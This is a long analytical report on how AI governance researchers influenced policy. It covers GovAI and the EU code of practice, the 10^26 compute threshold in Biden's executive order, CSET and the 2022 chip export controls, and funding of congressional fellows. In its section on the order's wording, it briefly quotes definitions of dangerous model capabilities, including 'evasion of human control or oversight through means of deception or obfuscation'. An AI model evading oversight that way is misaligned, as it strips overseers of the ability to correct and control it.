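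In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), CDT, a digital rights group, attributes the draft's treatment of discrimination to a narrow reading of the Act, under which a systemic risk has to result from a model's most advanced capabilities. The drafters may simply have thought this reading was correct. A different working group from Anderljung's was also responsible for the list of risks.

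Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. Meta refused. By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, plus xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter. It gave no reason for the fall in numbers. The safety and security chapter, which Anderljung worked on, applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so it probably doesn't affect most signatories. It matters to the largest ones because signing is a way to show that they comply with the Act. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests three weeks later.

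GovAI can confidently claim only a small part of this. The AI Act required a code, and the AI Office chose its drafters from a pool of volunteers, so without Anderljung someone else would have done the job. The final safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) names nine chairs and vice-chairs, only one of whom worked at GovAI. Other organisations also claim some credit. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* says the non-profit "contributed significantly", and HackerOne's *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* says the final text reflects many of the security company's recommendations.

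The case for the field as a whole is stronger. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the nine included Marta Ziosi of AIGI, Daniel Privitera, who had worked on AI risk management in Germany, and two people who had helped start Britain's AI Safety Institute. Without a field that trains and employs such people, the AI Office would probably have relied more on consultants, company staff and academics from related subjects.

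To find GovAI's own contribution, an evaluator could apply process tracing to one measure on incident reporting, comparing each draft with GovAI's earlier papers and with the written comments. If the wording matched a GovAI paper and nobody had asked for it in a comment, Anderljung would be a likely source. The evaluator would also need to check what companies were already doing, because the drafters may have copied good practice from them. AIGI's comparison of the third draft's 16 safety and security commitments with companies' published documents would be a useful place to start.

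### Matching researchers with congressional offices

The EU wrote only one code, so nobody can compare it with a code written without outside experts. *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in the US Congress that does allow this kind of comparison. The trial tested the Research-to-Policy Collaboration with 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers in child and family policy.

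Programme staff found out what evidence congressional offices needed, trained researchers to work with Congress without lobbying, and arranged meetings between the researchers and the offices. These meetings could lead to briefs, testimony or comments on a draft bill. Offices in the control group received only publicly available research material, and researchers in the control group took a conventional training course.

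The offices introduced 405 child and family bills in the following six months, and 108 of them contained language about research, such as a reference to a study or a call for a new one. Crowley and colleagues report that 23% more of the matched offices than of the control offices introduced a bill with such language. The two groups had not differed before the trial, and they were equally likely to introduce a child and family bill. The programme therefore seems to have changed how offices wrote bills but not how many they introduced.

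It isn't clear whether the 23% is a gap in percentage points or a relative increase. Across both groups, 65% of offices introduced at least one bill with research language. If the groups were the same size, a 23-point gap would mean about 77% against 54%, while a 23% relative increase would mean about 72% against 58%. On a simple comparison, the margin of error with 48 offices in each group is roughly 19 points either way. The larger gap would just exceed that margin, but the smaller one could easily be due to chance.

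The survey results are weaker. Staff in the matched offices rated research 7% more valuable for understanding issues, but no more valuable for making specific decisions or for defending positions they already held. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as that 7% about one time in 25, and the survey tested three such measures.

Most bills never become law, and mentioning research doesn't make a bill good. A bill that only calls for more study counts the same as one that builds on careful research. The trial also covered only one policy area over six months, in offices that had agreed to meet the programme's staff, and the team was testing its own programme.

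The results might not carry over to AI. Congressional offices that work on AI bills already hear from companies with plenty of technical staff, so an independent researcher could be either a valuable counterweight or one more voice among many. But the method takes little of researchers' time. In the pilot, around 30 researchers spent about 288 hours answering the 79 requests, or less than four hours per request, not counting the time of the staff who organised it. A centre that sends briefings to randomly chosen state legislators could add a third group of offices, which would get the same briefing and a meeting with a researcher. Comparing this group with the offices that got only the briefing would show whether the meeting adds anything.

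### Where convening goes wrong

Closed meetings often leave no public record, even where the host has promised one. The AI Office said it would give all participants the minutes of its workshops with developers, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they never received them. Civil society groups had to submit questions in advance through an app, and could respond during meetings only with emojis. One participant asked for a list of names but didn't get it, so she wrote down those she saw on the screen. Changes made at the end of drafting are the hardest for outsiders to trace. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access at that stage.

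Hosts also tend to invite people they know. GovAI's panel in November 2025 included Henry de Zoete, a former adviser to the British prime minister, who also spoke in New Delhi as AIGI's senior adviser. Another panellist, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had been a vice-chair for the EU code and had written a paper with GovAI researchers. By then he worked on international policy at Anthropic, one of the code's signatories. Both were obvious people to invite, but if the same small group attends every meeting, its agreement can look like a consensus of the whole field, and officials may never meet an economist or trade unionist who would have objected.

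Advice can also serve the interests of whoever organises it. The Commission paid three outside organisations to support the drafting of the code, and insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that these organisations reviewed or summarised written comments. All three had business ties to companies that the code would cover. Wavestone, the lead contractor, was helping Microsoft promote its AI assistant in France. According to Euronews (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman. A professor of public management consulted by the two groups said that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest, and the groups' investigation doesn't show that anyone slanted a summary. Organisers can be tempted to serve their own interests on a smaller scale too, such as when a think tank chooses the guests and questions for a roundtable and then writes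 the summary, or when a company asks friendly experts for comments so that it can say it consulted them.

Finally, organisations count meetings as results. GovAI calls 2025 its most active year for policy engagement, which describes its effort rather than its effect on policy. AIGI says the head of the EU AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, "reportedly" called its Vancouver workshop the highlight of her trip. It would be more useful to know whether her staff did anything differently afterwards. GovAI and AIGI also both list the survey on thresholds among their work, so it is easy to count twice.

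### Records that others could check

Most of these problems would be easier to spot if organisations kept a few simple records and decided in advance what evidence would count against their claims.

| Claim | Record to keep | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Officials rely on its advice | Dated log of each request, the answer and the hours spent | Most offices ask once and never return |
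| Its comments changed a company's framework | The draft, the comments and the published version | The company made only the changes it had already planned |
| Its meetings bring in new people | Share of guests attending for the first time | The same guests come to most meetings |
| Its secondee helped the host | The host's own list of the tasks completed | The host dropped the work when the secondee left |

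Confidentiality is a smaller obstacle to evaluation than it seems. The Chatham House Rule protects participants' identities, so a host can't publish the guest list, but it can publicly summarise the arguments and say how many guests came from companies, governments and universities. An outside evaluator could read private memos under a confidentiality agreement and report only how many of the recommendations officials followed. Regulators can also publish more. The companies that signed the EU code now meet the AI Office in a taskforce, which first met in January 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force*). The Office published its report of the July meeting 17 days later, according to the German news article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*.

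That report could help to test GovAI's influence. It states that companies may use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict proof. Such clauses let a company accept a risk because other models already pose it. GovAI researchers had published concerns about this practice in 2025, so the timing is consistent with influence, but regulators could easily have had the same concerns without reading their work. A dated record of the AI Office asking GovAI about these clauses would make the case for influence much stronger.

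Hosts can measure shared vocabulary directly. Before and after a meeting on risk tiers, each participant could sort the same ten imaginary models into tiers. If pairs of participants agreed on half of the models on average before the meeting and on 70% after it, the discussion probably helped. The host should give the same exercise to the participants' colleagues six months later, because the people who write a company's framework or a ministry's guidance may not have been at the meeting.

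## Two ideas traced from research to law

Few organisations have kept records like these, so an evaluator tracing an idea has to work from papers, laws, testimony and interviews with the people involved. Two ideas are documented well enough to trace this way: the training-compute threshold, and a ban on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. Both appeared in research papers before they appeared in rules, so the claim that the research influenced the rules passes Collier's hoop test but needs more evidence.

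### The training-compute threshold

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023) proposed special rules for "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general models that could threaten public safety. Four of its 24 authors listed GovAI as an employer. Eight worked at least partly for companies that build AI (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Cohere's research lab), and a ninth had contributed as an OpenAI contractor. Most of the rest came from universities and think tanks, and two came from the law firm Akin Gump.

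Nobody could reliably predict which models would turn out to be dangerous, so the paper called for rules that would apply before a model was known to be dangerous. It suggested starting with models trained with a very large amount of computation, and an appendix gave 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) as an example. It also warned that better data and algorithms can make up for less computing power, and that its definition wasn't precise enough for a regulation.

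These are the main dates:

- May 2023: Sam Altman of OpenAI tells a Senate hearing that the government might license and test models above a threshold of capabilities. OpenAI also suggests international inspection of projects above a threshold of capability or computing resources.
- July 2023: Anderljung and colleagues publish their paper.
- September 2023: Jeff Alstott of RAND gives a Senate subcommittee six recommendations on AI.
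- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order that makes companies report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold is 10^23.
- December 2023: EU negotiators agree on the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a safety bill that combined 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million.
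- January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order on his first day in office.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, a milder law, with a threshold of 10^26.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, which also uses 10^26.

As of December 2026 there is therefore no general federal threshold, but California's law has been in force since January and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's threshold still applies.

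### What the wording of the order shows

The executive order covers "dual-use foundation models" and doesn't use the word "frontier". Its definition lists three dangerous abilities: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks "through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation"; and permitting the "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

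Anderljung and colleagues had given four examples of dangerous capabilities. Besides persuasive disinformation, they listed letting a non-expert design and synthesise biological or chemical weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". Their footnote on cyberattacks mentions the "automation of vulnerability discovery and exploitation". The order omits disinformation and lists the other three in the same sequence.

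Two people working separately could easily choose the same three dangers, but they would be unlikely to describe them in almost the same words. If this match is twenty times as likely when the drafters worked from the paper as when they did not, an evaluator who first put the chance that they had at 30% would raise it to about 90%. Both texts may instead have drawn on an earlier document, or one of the paper's authors may have supplied the language directly. Either way, wording from this group of researchers very probably reached the order.

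The number is weaker evidence. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the most capable model on sale in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who wanted to cover the next generation of models but not existing ones would have been inclined to choose the next power of ten, 10^26. If the match was 80% likely with the paper's help and 40% likely without it, an evaluator who was initially 50% confident that the paper helped would move only to 67%. The order also gave narrow biological models their own threshold, whereas Anderljung and colleagues left them to other, more targeted rules, so somebody else probably supplied that part.

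### Rival explanations for the threshold

OpenAI's suggestion came two months before the paper, which makes companies a plausible source. But the suggestion concerned a future international body for far more powerful systems, and it gave no figure. OpenAI staff also helped write the paper (five of its authors had ties to the company, counting the contractor), so an evaluator can't cleanly separate the two explanations.

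Officials and their advisers are a stronger rival explanation. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released a letter in which Ted Cruz, its senior Republican at the time, asked RAND to explain its part in the order. Cruz cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked especially on section 4, which contains the reporting rule. RAND's spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND later told Fox News that its president, Jason Matheny, had "no role" in the order. Cruz also pointed out that the order contained all six of Alstott's recommendations. Cruz strongly opposed the order, and the match doesn't show who influenced whom, since by September RAND may already have known what the White House was planning.

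Some officials were already convinced that computing power mattered. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he argued in 2020 for paying less attention to data and more to computing power. He credits research on scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with more computation. A team at OpenAI did that research, so a company's technical work also contributed to the idea. Buchanan says the small White House group that shared his view included a Teddy Collins, who appears to be the Tantum Collins on the paper's list of authors. If so, the wording could have been passed on through personal contact as easily as through print.

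Compute is also easy to measure, and a legislator might have chosen it for that reason alone. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, when nobody can test what the model will do. This helps to explain why Washington and Brussels both chose a compute threshold, but compute was just as easy to measure in April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act without one. Legislators thought of it between 2021 and 2023, probably because large language models had succeeded and people who already had a proposal ready argued for it.

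The EU case is much less clear than the American one. EU negotiators reached a deal about six weeks after Biden signed the order, so they had time to borrow the idea. Yet they chose a compute threshold ten times lower, which would cover models already on the market. They also made the threshold a presumption that a company can contest, and let the Commission designate models on other grounds, such as the number of users. Anderljung and colleagues had also recommended looking beyond compute, but that precaution is obvious enough that the overlap is weak evidence of borrowing.

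These probabilities are judgements based on the evidence above:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| The order's definition drew on the paper's wording | 90% |
| The paper contributed to the order's figure of 10^26 | 70% |
| The order would have had some compute threshold without the paper | 75% |
| The paper contributed to the EU's threshold, directly or through the order | 50% |
| The state laws took their figure from the order or from bills that copied it | 90% |

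The first and third rows are compatible. The paper may have supplied the wording of a rule that the White House would probably have written anyway, in which case it mostly affected the rule's form. The EU estimate is the least certain, because the only evidence for it is timing and a general resemblance.

GovAI's later work on compute can't have caused any of the 2023 decisions. In 2024 its researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended using training compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. GovAI presents its 2025 forecast of model numbers as a way to inform rules of this kind. It forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26 operations. These figures could help legislators decide when to raise a threshold. A later GovAI paper, *From Principles to Rules*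 (2024), lists *Frontier AI Regulation*, Biden's order and the AI Act in neighbouring footnotes, but this doesn't show who influenced whom.

RAND's drafts and the White House's successive versions of section 4 could settle the American case. If a draft from before July 2023 already contained 10^26, the paper could not be the source of that number. For the EU, the useful documents would be the negotiating texts from November and December 2023, with any notes on why 10^25 replaced other options.

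### Why licensing didn't travel with it

In the same paper, Anderljung and colleagues considered requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model, and perhaps even to develop one, but this idea did not become law. Licensing came under the third of their three building blocks for regulation: processes for setting safety standards, reporting rules that let regulators see what companies are building, and ways to make companies comply.

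Biden's order took up the first two blocks. It directed the government's standards agency to write guidelines and required companies to report, but it did not require anyone to get permission to release a model. Congress had not passed a licensing law by December 2026, although Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had published a bipartisan framework for one in September 2023.

This comparison is useful because licensing and the threshold had the same authors, the same publication date and much the same readers. Licensing also had more public support from OpenAI, since Altman had recommended it to the Senate in person. So neither appearing in a well-timed paper nor having a company's backing is enough to get an idea into law.

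The most convincing difference is legal authority. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from companies. A general licensing system would need a new statute, an agency to run it, and staff able to judge whether a model is safe. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), a GovAI review of the US government's existing powers over AI, had already covered both export controls and the Defense Production Act. Three of its authors (Jade Leung, Markus Anderljung and Cullen O'Keefe) were also among the six lead authors of the 2023 paper.

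Licensing also creates more opponents than a threshold does. A threshold only determines who is covered, and a legislature can attach whatever duty it likes, from publishing a safety framework to reporting an accident. A licensing requirement can stop a company from selling its product, and it may protect large firms that can afford the paperwork. Even the paper described licences as probably justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of a sufficient chance of large-scale harm and other approaches seemed inadequate.

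Events in 2026 give some support to the point about legal authority. According to Encode, an advocacy group, newspapers reported that the White House was considering an executive order requiring government testing and approval of models before release. The president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to drug approval. The Commerce Department also sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to one of its models, as Chris McGuire, a former official, explained on ChinaTalk. The department used export-control powers it already had. In both cases the worry was that the newest models could help hackers, so officials now had some of the evidence that the 2023 paper listed as a condition.

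The 2023 paper is unlikely to have caused this revival, since most people already know how drug approval works. There is perhaps a 15% chance that it contributed to the 2026 proposals in any traceable way.

### What CSET proposed on chips

The second idea can be traced over a longer period and has better sources. In January 2019 the US Commerce Department was asking for views on how to control exports of emerging technologies. CSET, which had only just opened, replied that democratic countries would face substantial risks if they lost their lead in AI (CSET, 2019).

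Its researchers later made more specific proposals. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) compared possible targets and concluded that controls on most AI software and data would fail or do harm, and that the best target was chipmaking equipment. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands sold 94% of it, the machines were huge and rare, and the most advanced ones took decades of experience to build.

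Flynn advised against broad controls on the chips themselves, at least until the equipment was controlled. His example was the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. When the US government stopped Intel from supplying its processors, China used a local design, and the machine became the fastest in the world. Intel lost the sale, and the Chinese chip industry gained hundreds of millions of dollars and valuable experience.

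Two months later, Khan and Flynn (2020) examined what equipment controls might achieve in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. They estimated that China had 15.2% of the world's chipmaking capacity, or 3% after adjusting for quality. Without the more advanced machines, the adjusted share would fall to 0.2%. They wanted the United States and its allies to keep selling chips to China for peaceful commercial purposes, but not to its military or surveillance agencies. Chinese customers who could buy foreign chips would have less reason to pay for a domestic industry, so China would stay dependent on imports.

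### Motives that existed without CSET

American officials wanted to slow China's chip industry before CSET published any of this. The United States had restricted technology exports to China on military grounds since the Cold War. In 2019 the Trump administration blacklisted the telecoms company Huawei, and in 2020 it applied the foreign direct product rule, which extends American control to goods made abroad with American technology. The administration also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and worked with the Dutch government to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China.

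Other researchers had made the case for equipment controls. A commission on AI that Congress had created recommended them, according to Abdelhady's *National Security Commission on AI Recommends Export Controls on Semiconductor Hardware* (January 2020). CSIS's *AI Export Controls for National Security* lists the commission, CSET and the Center for a New American Security as groups that had published such proposals. The commission wasn't fully independent of CSET, because Matheny, CSET's founding director, sat on it.

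The Pentagon worried that the Chinese military was catching up. Some former officials told WIRED (*Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*) that their concern had little to do with AI. They pointed to reports that a Chinese company had used American software to design chips for a supercomputer that helped develop hypersonic missiles. Others worried about cyberattacks, biological weapons or an AI that could build better AI.

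So the United States would likely (perhaps 80%) have tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment in the early 2020s even if CSET had never existed. The controls on AI chips are harder to explain this way.

### What the government did in October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. These restrictions went much further than those proposed in the CSET papers.

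| Element of the policy | The 2020 papers by Flynn and Khan | Other known sources |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Their main recommendation | The congressional commission, the Trump administration |
| Near-total ban on the best AI chips | Against it, except for military and surveillance users | White House staff in 2021 |
| Acting before allies agreed | They wanted joint action with Japan and the Netherlands | Officials' impatience with slow talks |
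| Control of foreign-made goods | Allies would impose their own controls | The rule used against Huawei in 2020 |

Other work at CSET was closer to the final policy, though still far from a ban. A February 2020 report co-written by Tarun Chhabra recommended that the United States and its allies coordinate their terms for exporting leading AI chips to China.

The change came after CSET researchers Chhabra, Matheny, Buchanan and Saif Khan joined the Biden White House, where they worked with McGuire, a State Department official who had led research for the congressional commission. According to WIRED, some officials decided in 2021 that keeping China dependent on American supplies would no longer be enough. Chinese developers could buy the best chips, and nobody knew what a model trained on a great many of them might do.

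According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (2026), the technology staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, set out their approach in an internal strategy paper. Cabinet-level officials approved it by summer 2021. The staff assumed that computing power and AI ability would grow exponentially together, so small early restrictions would have large effects later.

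The Treasury objected that a ban would push China to build its own chips and cost Washington its influence. Flynn and Khan had made nearly the same argument in 2020 for continuing to sell chips. Former CSET researchers were therefore overriding an argument from CSET's own publications, which is strong evidence that the policy did not simply follow the papers. Those researchers could answer that the new rule also covered equipment, which was Flynn's main condition, but Khan and Flynn had wanted to keep selling ordinary chips even if equipment was controlled.

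The decision took more than a year after that. Treasury and Commerce wanted narrower controls, and chip companies lobbied hard against the plan. But officials wanted to act before Chinese firms could buy Nvidia's new H100 chip. In August 2022 China held large military exercises around Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island. One official told the Carnegie Endowment that this "enabled us to pull the trigger". Events outside any research agenda had a large effect on the timing.

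### Whether the papers or the people carried the idea

Several participants credit individuals. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, recalled a breakfast at which Chhabra and Matheny told him they were planning something big and would need his help. Matheny left in mid-2022, before the rule came out. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which drew on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that several former officials describe Chhabra as a key architect. A former Commerce official said that the team had "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go" under existing law. Commerce had often argued for milder controls, so this remark is more persuasive than praise from Chhabra's allies.

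Buchanan's account supports this. He told ChinaTalk that he and others had worked out the theory in 2019 and 2020, and that the cumbersome part was getting the government to act. When he made a point in one meeting, a colleague replied, "you've worked out the theory, but what we're doing here is practice".

Officials can also revise an idea after the paper proposing it is published. After the 2022 rule, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China, with performance just inside the limits. Officials then spent months arguing about where to set the new limits. Commerce suggested letting Nvidia sell a chip close to the A800, but the other agencies and the White House refused, and the October 2023 rule banned both the A800 and the H800. Buchanan now thinks the 2022 rule should have used performance density (roughly, computing power per unit of chip area), the measure officials adopted in 2023.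 Nobody writing a think-tank report in 2020 could have got this detail right.

The papers still gave supporters of the controls an answer to the Treasury's objection. The Carnegie Endowment reports that research by CSET and the congressional commission indicated that China would find it very hard to replace foreign chipmaking machines. This research took detailed work on supply chains that a busy official would not have had time to do. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, named CSET and the commission as the two most influential outside institutions on the subject. Writing the papers also prepared the researchers for the arguments they later had in government, as Dafoe's field-building model would predict.

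There is about a 90% chance that former CSET staff contributed substantially to the October 2022 controls, and about an 80% chance that they mattered more as officials than as authors. Without them, there is perhaps a 25% chance that the United States would have imposed a near-total ban on top AI chips by the end of 2022. This last estimate is the least certain, because McGuire had reached similar views by another route and the Pentagon also wanted action.

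CSET deserves a smaller share of the credit than its former staff, because Matheny and Chhabra would both have been strong candidates for White House jobs in 2021 without it. Matheny had already directed the research agency of the US intelligence services, according to U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), and Chhabra had worked on President Obama's National Security Council staff. CSET probably gave them two years to study chips alongside people thinking about the same problem, and a list of colleagues to hire.

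It may also have made the hiring easier. Matheny brought in Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow experts from universities and other bodies. According to records the Washington Examiner obtained for *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Georgetown University kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed it. Buchanan says he followed all the legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. Critics see a conflict of interest in such arrangements. They matter for judging influence because they let a person move quickly from a university to the White House without giving up the university job.

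Ideas that depend on particular people in government are vulnerable when those people leave. Under the second Trump administration, the National Security Council lost much of its technical staff. In The Wire China, a former official compared the result to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". In August 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China in return for 15% of the revenue, reversing a ban his administration had imposed earlier that year. Most of the Biden-era controls were still in place then, but their direction had become much less predictable. Trump also revoked the order that contained the compute threshold, but the threshold survived because state legislators had copied it into their own bills.

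This much influence doesn't show that the effect was good. China responded to the controls by restricting exports of critical minerals, and its purchases of chipmaking equipment rose at first, partly because Dutch and Japanese rules were looser than American ones. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who oversaw the controls, called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand". Supporters reply that the controls bought time at the most important stage of AI development. In the counterfactual formula, the first term is unusually large for CSET's alumni, but people dispute whether the second is positive or negative.

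The evidence on both questions comes mostly from interviews, and the three main accounts probably rely on many of the same people. Participants also have reasons to remember themselves as far-sighted, especially now that AI has become so important. Checking their memories would require the 2021 strategy paper, the agencies' written objections and the early drafts of the rule. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can start requesting Biden's White House records in January 2030, although classified ones may stay closed for much longer. A draft from the 2020–21 transition that already banned AI chips would suggest that the group brought the idea with them. If the ban first appeared in a Pentagon memo, the case for their influence would be much weaker.

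## Independence, funders and whose views are heard

CSET, whose former staff helped to bring about the chip controls, has had one dominant donor. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, granted it $55 million before its 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021, according to Politico's October 2023 investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. CSET says it has "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. Nothing in the history of the chip controls suggests that the donor asked for them. Critics of the field would answer that a donor can influence policy without asking for it, by paying to train and employ the people who will write it.

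### Private salaries in congressional offices

Politico wrote mainly about Horizon. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first fellows, and by autumn 2023 they were working in some of the most important offices for AI law. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading on AI for majority leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just published his licensing framework. His fellow had come straight from a job at OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and for two committees with a lot of influence over AI rules.

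Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told Politico that this was a conflict of interest. He thinks congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues where the organisation paying them has specific policy interests, and shouldn't draft bills or brief legislators on subjects where that organisation's backers might gain. Open Philanthropy wanted Congress to act on catastrophic risks from AI. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor had invested in Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts with this funding would help bring in a licensing system whose requirements only a few rich companies could meet. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected mostly to the lack of disclosure. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby group paying for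 foreign policy staff through a foundation that looked independent.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. He also argued that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare their smaller rivals. Aides to Blumenthal and Heinrich said the senators made their own decisions, and Young's office said its fellow did little work on AI.

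Zwetsloot may well be right about screening, but that doesn't tell us what views the fellows hold. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the programme would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Even without screening, a fellowship started by a funder known for worrying about catastrophe will probably attract people who share the worry. Horizon could check this by surveying each cohort anonymously on which AI risks Congress should deal with first, and publishing the answers. It could also say each year what share of its money comes from Coefficient Giving, a question that Zwetsloot left unanswered in 2023.

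The claim that the network "took over Washington" looks exaggerated in hindsight. Licensing was the policy critics feared most. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people in another philanthropic network and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked them to keep it off the public internet, which RAND said was because it wasn't final. Licensing had a draft, sympathetic experts and a senator with a Horizon fellow in his office, but Congress still hasn't passed it. The fellows may have changed smaller things, such as definitions and hearing questions, but nobody has published work tracing such changes to them.

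AI companies have also helped to pay for congressional fellows. Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, described six AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) placed in Senate offices that October. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money, and Horizon added $150,000. The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI. AAAS said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where they worked. Stretton objected to this arrangement too, comparing it to banks paying for the staff of the Banking Committee.

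TechCongress has gone furthest to avoid conflicts of interest over funding. It started with money from a co-founder of LinkedIn, but by 2023 it refused corporate donations and relied on foundations such as Knight and Ford. Its founder, Travis Moore, is wary of applicants who want to work only on AI. This approach removes most of the conflict, because a foundation with broad interests gains little from one clause in an AI bill, but it wouldn't suit Horizon, which exists to supply specialists in AI and biotechnology.

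Both sides agree that the fellowships fill a gap Congress created. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and has little money for expert staff. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, told Bordelon that fellows typically leave within a year or two, so the expertise never builds up. Zwetsloot would prefer permanent staff and hopes that programmes like his will become unnecessary. Moore was still making the same case in Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), where he said that Congress's technical expertise "needs to live in-house".

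Fellowships are also a small part of the private money around Congress. Five big technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, on all issues and not only AI, according to Lazzaro (2023) in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. More than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI, according to Tanglis and O'Grady in *Generative Influence*. Shaw (2026) reported in June, in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, that an industry non-profit had flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet companies including Google and Nvidia while those companies were lobbying Congress to override state AI laws.

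Estimates for the other side are rougher. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix (2024), in an interview for *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that non-profits linked to effective altruism spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. That would cover about 65 fellows a year at Horizon's current pay, but Horizon has placed only a little over 80 since 2022, so the figure looks too high for Horizon alone.

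But money is a poor measure of influence here. A congressional aide knows that a lobbyist speaks for a client and can discount the advice, but a fellow works in the office as a colleague, and people who read the fellow's memos may not know who pays the fellow's salary. Skaggs's demand for full disclosure is therefore the easiest of the critics' proposals to accept, since it would impose almost no burden and wouldn't stop any office from getting an expert. Stretton's rule would be much more disruptive because, applied strictly, it would bar Horizon's AI fellows from working on AI.

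### A close-knit field

The criticism that the field is a closed community is broader, because it would apply even if every funder had good motives. The main study is Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. They began the research in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field through his FTX Future Fund, which collapsed with his company later that year. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors took FTX money to get a term off teaching without looking into why it was offered.

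Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions) have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They studied four of its practices: building a community through web forums and career advice, forecasting AI progress, publishing safety research, and running prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which builds on their work, they used an ethnographic method, observing how people behaved on forums and forecasting platforms and in competitions.

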